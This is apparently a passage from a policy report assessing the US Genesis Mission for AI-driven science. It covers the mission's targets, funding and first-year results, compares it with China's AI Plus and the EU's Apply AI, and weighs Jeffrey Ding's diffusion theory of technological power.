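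A government can shorten a development cycle by ordering a product before testing ends, so that production and testing overlap. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, so a faster design would have saved almost no time. The American government did save time by ordering doses and paying for production before the trials ended, which let Moderna start deliveries as soon as the vaccine was authorised. If the vaccine had failed, the government would have paid for millions of useless doses, a risk few companies would take alone.

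Only a government can set shorter deadlines for its own approvals, though AI may help officials meet them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set deadlines of no more than 18 months for decisions on new reactors.

### The Genesis Mission's order and aim

The Genesis Mission is the main American attempt to combine these public resources with private AI. Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order compares the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a working platform on at least one of them.

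The programme's best-known aim, which IFP quotes as "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade," does not appear in the order. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) instead refers to doubling the country's research and development output, which is easier because a country can double its output by hiring twice as many scientists.

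Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of 7.2 per cent a year. By Bloom and co-authors' measure, American research productivity has fallen by 5.1 per cent a year since the 1930s. If that decline continued without the programme, productivity would be about 40 per cent lower after a decade, and doubling today's level would mean reaching more than three times that lower figure. The published aim has no unit or starting value, so supporters and critics will probably still disagree in 2035 about whether the country reached it.

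### The platform

The American Science and Security Platform is meant to link the computers, data, AI models and instruments of the 17 national laboratories. A Department of Energy presentation describes two main parts. The American Science Cloud gives researchers a common way to access datasets, models and supercomputers. The Transformational AI Models Consortium prepares data and builds models and agents that different projects can reuse.

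A materials scientist using the platform could ask an AI agent to find old measurements, train a surrogate model on them and simulate the most promising candidates in detail. A robotic laboratory in another state could then make the best few. The platform would save much of the time scientists spend applying for access and converting files, but it would not shorten the hours each sample needs in the furnace.

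Nvidia and the US Department of Energy are building two supercomputers, Equinox and Solstice, for AI-accelerated research at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. According to Nvidia's *Powering the Next American Century*, Equinox will have 10,000 GPUs and Solstice will have 100,000.

### Which of the challenges can anyone measure?

In February 2026 the Department of Energy published a document with 26 challenges, including fusion power, critical minerals, water forecasts and the physics of the early universe. The table lists some of the document's targets but omits those for the grid and most of those for nuclear weapons, which earlier sections cover.

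| Challenge | Target | How easy it is to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Deployment at least twice as fast, operating costs cut by more than half | Easy for costs, harder for schedules |
| New materials | Years or decades to reach the market cut to months or a few years | Depends on the material and the starting point |
| Plutonium purification | Development of new methods cut from months to days | Easy inside the laboratories, probably secret outside |
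| Biotechnology | Industrial production sped up "by orders of magnitude" | Impossible without a starting point |
| Nuclear clean-up | A "significant" cut in a $540 billion liability | Easy to track, but no figure for success |
| Microelectronics | "Leapfrogging" foreign chip technology | No figure |
| Data centres | Faster development and deployment | No figure |

The nuclear target is the most precise, but its baseline still matters. The last two reactors completed in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took more than ten years to build and finished about seven years late. An experienced crew might build the next one twice as fast without AI.

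The microelectronics challenge matters most to this report because better chips can in turn improve AI. The department wants to use AI to design materials, devices and manufacturing processes together. This is sensible because a new transistor material is of little use if factories can't process it. But the plan has no target for speed, cost or energy use by which to judge, in five years, whether it has improved American chips.

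IFP's main criticism is that the programme has 26 goals, while the Manhattan Project had one. It also thinks the department should decide whether to prioritise the platform or the challenges, because a tool for all scientists needs broad, well-organised data, while cleaning up nuclear waste needs models of a few specific plants. IFP would concentrate on work companies are unlikely to do, such as basic science, classified research and grid coordination. It is more doubtful about general AI models and automated laboratories, where private companies have moved quickly.

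IFP recognises that shortening the list of challenges would be politically difficult, because each national laboratory has its own specialities and supporters in Congress, and some would lose out. In July the administration instead announced additional challenges on new subjects, such as childhood cancer and veterans' health. More agencies now have a reason to contribute money and data, but the programme's purpose is even harder to explain.

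A long list is easier to defend if the department treats it as a set of cheap experiments and stops most of them. The rules for its smaller awards allow this. Each team gets $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to build one research process that uses AI and measure whether AI gives it an advantage. Officials decide, normally after six months, whether the team may compete for $6 million to $15 million over three years. The requirement to measure the advantage may be more useful than the programme's headline goal.

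### The money and the partners

FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) reports that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, declined in February to say how much it would cost. Early funding was modest. IFP counts $320 million in awards for the platform and about $294 million for the challenges, mostly from the Energy Department's ordinary budget. The administration also asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing, which would support the mission, but the House signalled that it would leave the money out.

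The total grew in July, when the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, lists some of them. The defence department expected to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget, the Department of Energy over $250 million, and NASA over $100 million across several years. These come to about $1.85 billion, most of it from the defence department. Companies and other partners promised a further $800 million, some of it in kind. Google's $40 million consists of AI tokens and cloud credits, which probably cost Google less than their listed price.

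Much of the federal money isn't new. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that it comes from existing agencies, including NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), while total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that the president asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. That one-year cut of about $4.8 billion would nearly equal what all the agencies have committed to Genesis.

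Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official under President Biden, told Liu that the awards were a good idea but no substitute for the NSF, which paid for decades of the research behind today's AI. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Even if he is right about his office, the country could end up with better research tools but fewer researchers to use them. Congress has the final decision on the NSF's budget, which it kept at about $8.8 billion for 2026.

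Twenty-four organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed agreements with the department in December 2025. The agreements are not binding, according to Power Magazine. The companies offer computing power and expertise in exchange for access to the laboratories' data and scientists. This helps public researchers keep up with industry, but companies that sell worldwide may also pass the benefits to foreign customers.

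### Results after one year

Gil had promised to show a first working version of the platform in 2026. The department held a summit on 22 July, a month before the order's deadline, and said the winning teams would get access to the platform's agents, models and supercomputers. Neither its announcement nor the White House's included a measured gain in research speed.

The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 awards. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The department had received more than 5,000 applications, according to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*, so about one in 18 succeeded. The largest award, $60 million over three years or about a fifth of the money, goes to a project that aims to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply.

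In October the Department of Energy added 12 large awards worth $159 million, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). In one, Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, will use AI to speed up the design of chips for space, high radiation and extreme cold. Such chips are useful in satellites and weapons but will be of little use in data centres.

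At the start of December, Nvidia was still describing the Genesis Mission's first year mainly by its hundreds of projects and thousands of proposals (EconoTimes, *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, 2026). These numbers show that scientists want the funding. The clearest published result is still Aires Tide, the warhead test vehicle, which probably owes much to 3D printing.

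It is too early to call the programme a failure, because nine-month projects chosen in July can't finish before spring 2027. The order requires a yearly report to the president on measurable advances but doesn't require anyone to publish it. Outsiders would learn more if the small teams' measurements were published, including those that showed no advantage.

### China's AI Plus

China's most prominent AI policy emphasises the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its *Opinions on Deeply Implementing the "AI Plus" Action*, which cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for use of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It doesn't define use, so officials might count any phone with a chatbot towards the target.

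The National Development and Reform Commission, which is the state planning agency, and the National Energy Administration followed in September with a plan for AI in energy. By 2027 they want at least five specialised large models in deep use in fields such as grids, power generation, coal, oil and gas, along with at least ten demonstration projects that others can copy and a hundred typical uses. They want Chinese AI for energy to lead the world by 2030.

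In January 2026 the industry ministry and seven other departments published a similar plan for factories, with targets for 2027 that include 1,000 industrial agents and 500 typical uses. Officials can check whether these targets have been met more easily than whether scientific productivity has doubled. But because the targets are counts of models and projects, a utility could help meet them by installing a model that saves neither time nor money.

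At least some Chinese industrial companies are using AI in their operations. In May 2025 the state-owned power company Huaneng began using 100 driverless electric trucks, with technology from Huawei, at its Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia. The appliance maker Midea uses AI agents to coordinate work in a washing-machine factory in Jingzhou, and China's two main grid companies use their own large models. But there is no good evidence of how much these systems raise output or lower costs across whole industries.

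State ownership makes adoption easier to organise. Two state-owned companies run nearly all of China's grid, while the United States has about 3,000 electric utilities, many of them small. If a tool works at State Grid, that one company can deploy it across most of the country. In the United States, a supplier has to persuade many separate utilities, and often their regulators. However, a bad choice by State Grid would also affect most of China.

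Central targets also encourage waste. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. Local officials had built data centres to please their superiors and attract investment, and many of the centres had too few customers. In July Xi Jinping questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

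### Europe and the three approaches compared

The European Union also emphasises adoption. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy*, from October 2025, directs about €1 billion towards the use of AI in industry and public services. Europe has an advantage in measuring adoption because its statistics office, Eurostat, asks companies in every member state the same questions. Eurostat found that 20 per cent of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. The share was 42 per cent in Denmark and about 5 per cent in Romania, so common rules and funding don't guarantee similar adoption.

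| | United States: Genesis Mission | China: AI Plus | European Union: Apply AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Faster science and engineering | Use of AI throughout the economy | Use in industry and public services |
| Related target | Double research productivity within a decade | Over 90% use of smart devices and agents by 2030 | 75% of companies using cloud computing, AI or data analysis by 2030 |
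| Main methods | National laboratories, research awards, company partners | Ministry plans, state companies, local subsidies | Grants, shared computing, help for small companies |
| Main weakness | Little about mass production or adoption | Targets count use rather than benefit | Few leading AI developers |

The Chinese and American programmes do differ, but the contrast is easy to exaggerate. China's AI Plus covers scientific research too, and the American government has separate policies for adoption. American companies also buy a lot of AI without any national plan. The difference matters most in sectors where the state owns or closely regulates the users of AI, such as electricity and weapons.

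### Jeffrey Ding's theory

Scholars of great powers have long asked whether a country should put discovery or adoption first. A common answer is that countries rise by dominating a leading sector, a new industry that grows unusually fast. George Modelski and William Thompson developed one version in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), in which early innovators earn exceptional profits before others copy them, and those profits help pay for further innovation and military strength.

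In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which improve over time and have uses in many industries. In his view, the country that spreads these technologies most widely through its own economy benefits most. To do that, it needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt them, more than it needs brilliant inventors.

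Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. For the first, the leading-sector explanation of Britain's rise emphasises cotton textiles, while Ding emphasises the slower spread of iron machinery through many trades. France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair machines.

The second case, from about 1870 to 1914, probably supports the theory best. Germany made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes and was very strong in electrical equipment, yet the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American industry, helped by colleges that trained many mechanical engineers. America's huge market and natural resources must also have contributed.

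In the late twentieth century Japan led in consumer electronics and, by the late 1980s, made about half of the world's chips. Many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it failed to do so because American companies adopted computers more widely and American universities trained more software engineers. This case is less clear, because Japan also had a property crash and an ageing population.

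General-purpose technologies can take decades to spread. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors did not supply half of the power in American factories until about 1920, some 40 years after the first central power stations. Factories had been laid out around a single steam engine and long drive shafts. Owners gained most when they redesigned the whole building around small motors, but many waited to do so until their old equipment wore out.

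According to the leading-sector view, the country with the best AI models and chips will gain the most, and gain early. Liu reports that Ding instead expects the gains to arrive later and go to the country that spreads AI most effectively through research and production. In that case, the seven-month American lead in models would matter little. If the share of companies using AI rises by five percentage points a year, a country that starts seven months late will be about three points behind.

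### Testing the theories on adoption and manufacturing

In late 2025 about 18 per cent of American companies used AI, according to the Census Bureau, and the share has risen since. Eurostat's figure for Europe was close, at 20 per cent, although the American survey includes companies with fewer than ten employees, which tend to use less AI. The United States was far ahead of Europe in models and AI chips but not obviously ahead in the share of companies using AI. That fits Ding's view that invention and adoption are separate achievements.

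A country's AI adoption rate doesn't show that adoption makes it powerful. A company that occasionally uses AI to write emails may count the same as one that has redesigned its factory. Deeper use can also reduce productivity at first, as Kristina McElheran and colleagues found in American factories in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025). This was especially true of older companies, though early adopters later grew faster.

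The profits in AI chips fit the leading-sector view better. Nvidia's gross margin has been above 70 per cent, so after the direct cost of its products it has more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales to spend on research and other things. The US government has also used its control of chips to restrict a rival's access to computing power within months. Ding's theory is mainly about economic growth over decades, and both theories can be right if governments care about different periods and kinds of power.

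China's manufacturing capacity gives it a large advantage in turning designs into products. China produces nearly 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing output by value added, and the United States about 17 per cent. The gap is much wider in some industries that matter in war. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, one Chinese company built more commercial ships by tonnage in 2024 than American shipyards had built since the Second World War.

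Suppose AI gives the United States a new missile three years before China, and American factories make 500 a year. If Chinese factories can make 2,000 equally good copies a year, China will have as many missiles as the United States after one year of production. The American lead would still matter, particularly if a war happened in those first three years, but faster design would not preserve it.

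Chips are different because the most advanced factories are neither American nor Chinese. The American share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to about 10 per cent in 2022. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group forecast that the United States would have 28 per cent of capacity for the most advanced logic chips by 2032, up from almost none, largely because of subsidies and new plants. Public money for chip factories could do more for national power than another improvement in design software.

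Ding has doubted China's ability to spread new technologies. In 2024 testimony to a congressional commission, Ding calculated that China ranked about 14th in the world on average across measures of innovation, but only about 47th across measures of diffusion through its economy. Chinese factories don't fit this pattern well. They installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, which was 54 per cent of the world's total and almost nine times as many as American factories installed. Most robots repeat programmed movements and use little AI, but a factory that already has robots, sensors and engineers to maintain them is well placed to adopt AI. China may adopt technology quickly in large factories but slowly in small companies, hospitals and offices.

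AI could also spread faster than electricity did. It needs no new wiring in most offices, and agents can write some of the software that connects it to a company's existing systems. Relying on agents for this work would reduce the need for the engineers central to Ding's theory. But easy access doesn't guarantee use, as Anthropic found when it gave social scientists its coding agent. Factories and utilities also have to change equipment, safety rules and jobs, so they will probably take longer to adopt AI.
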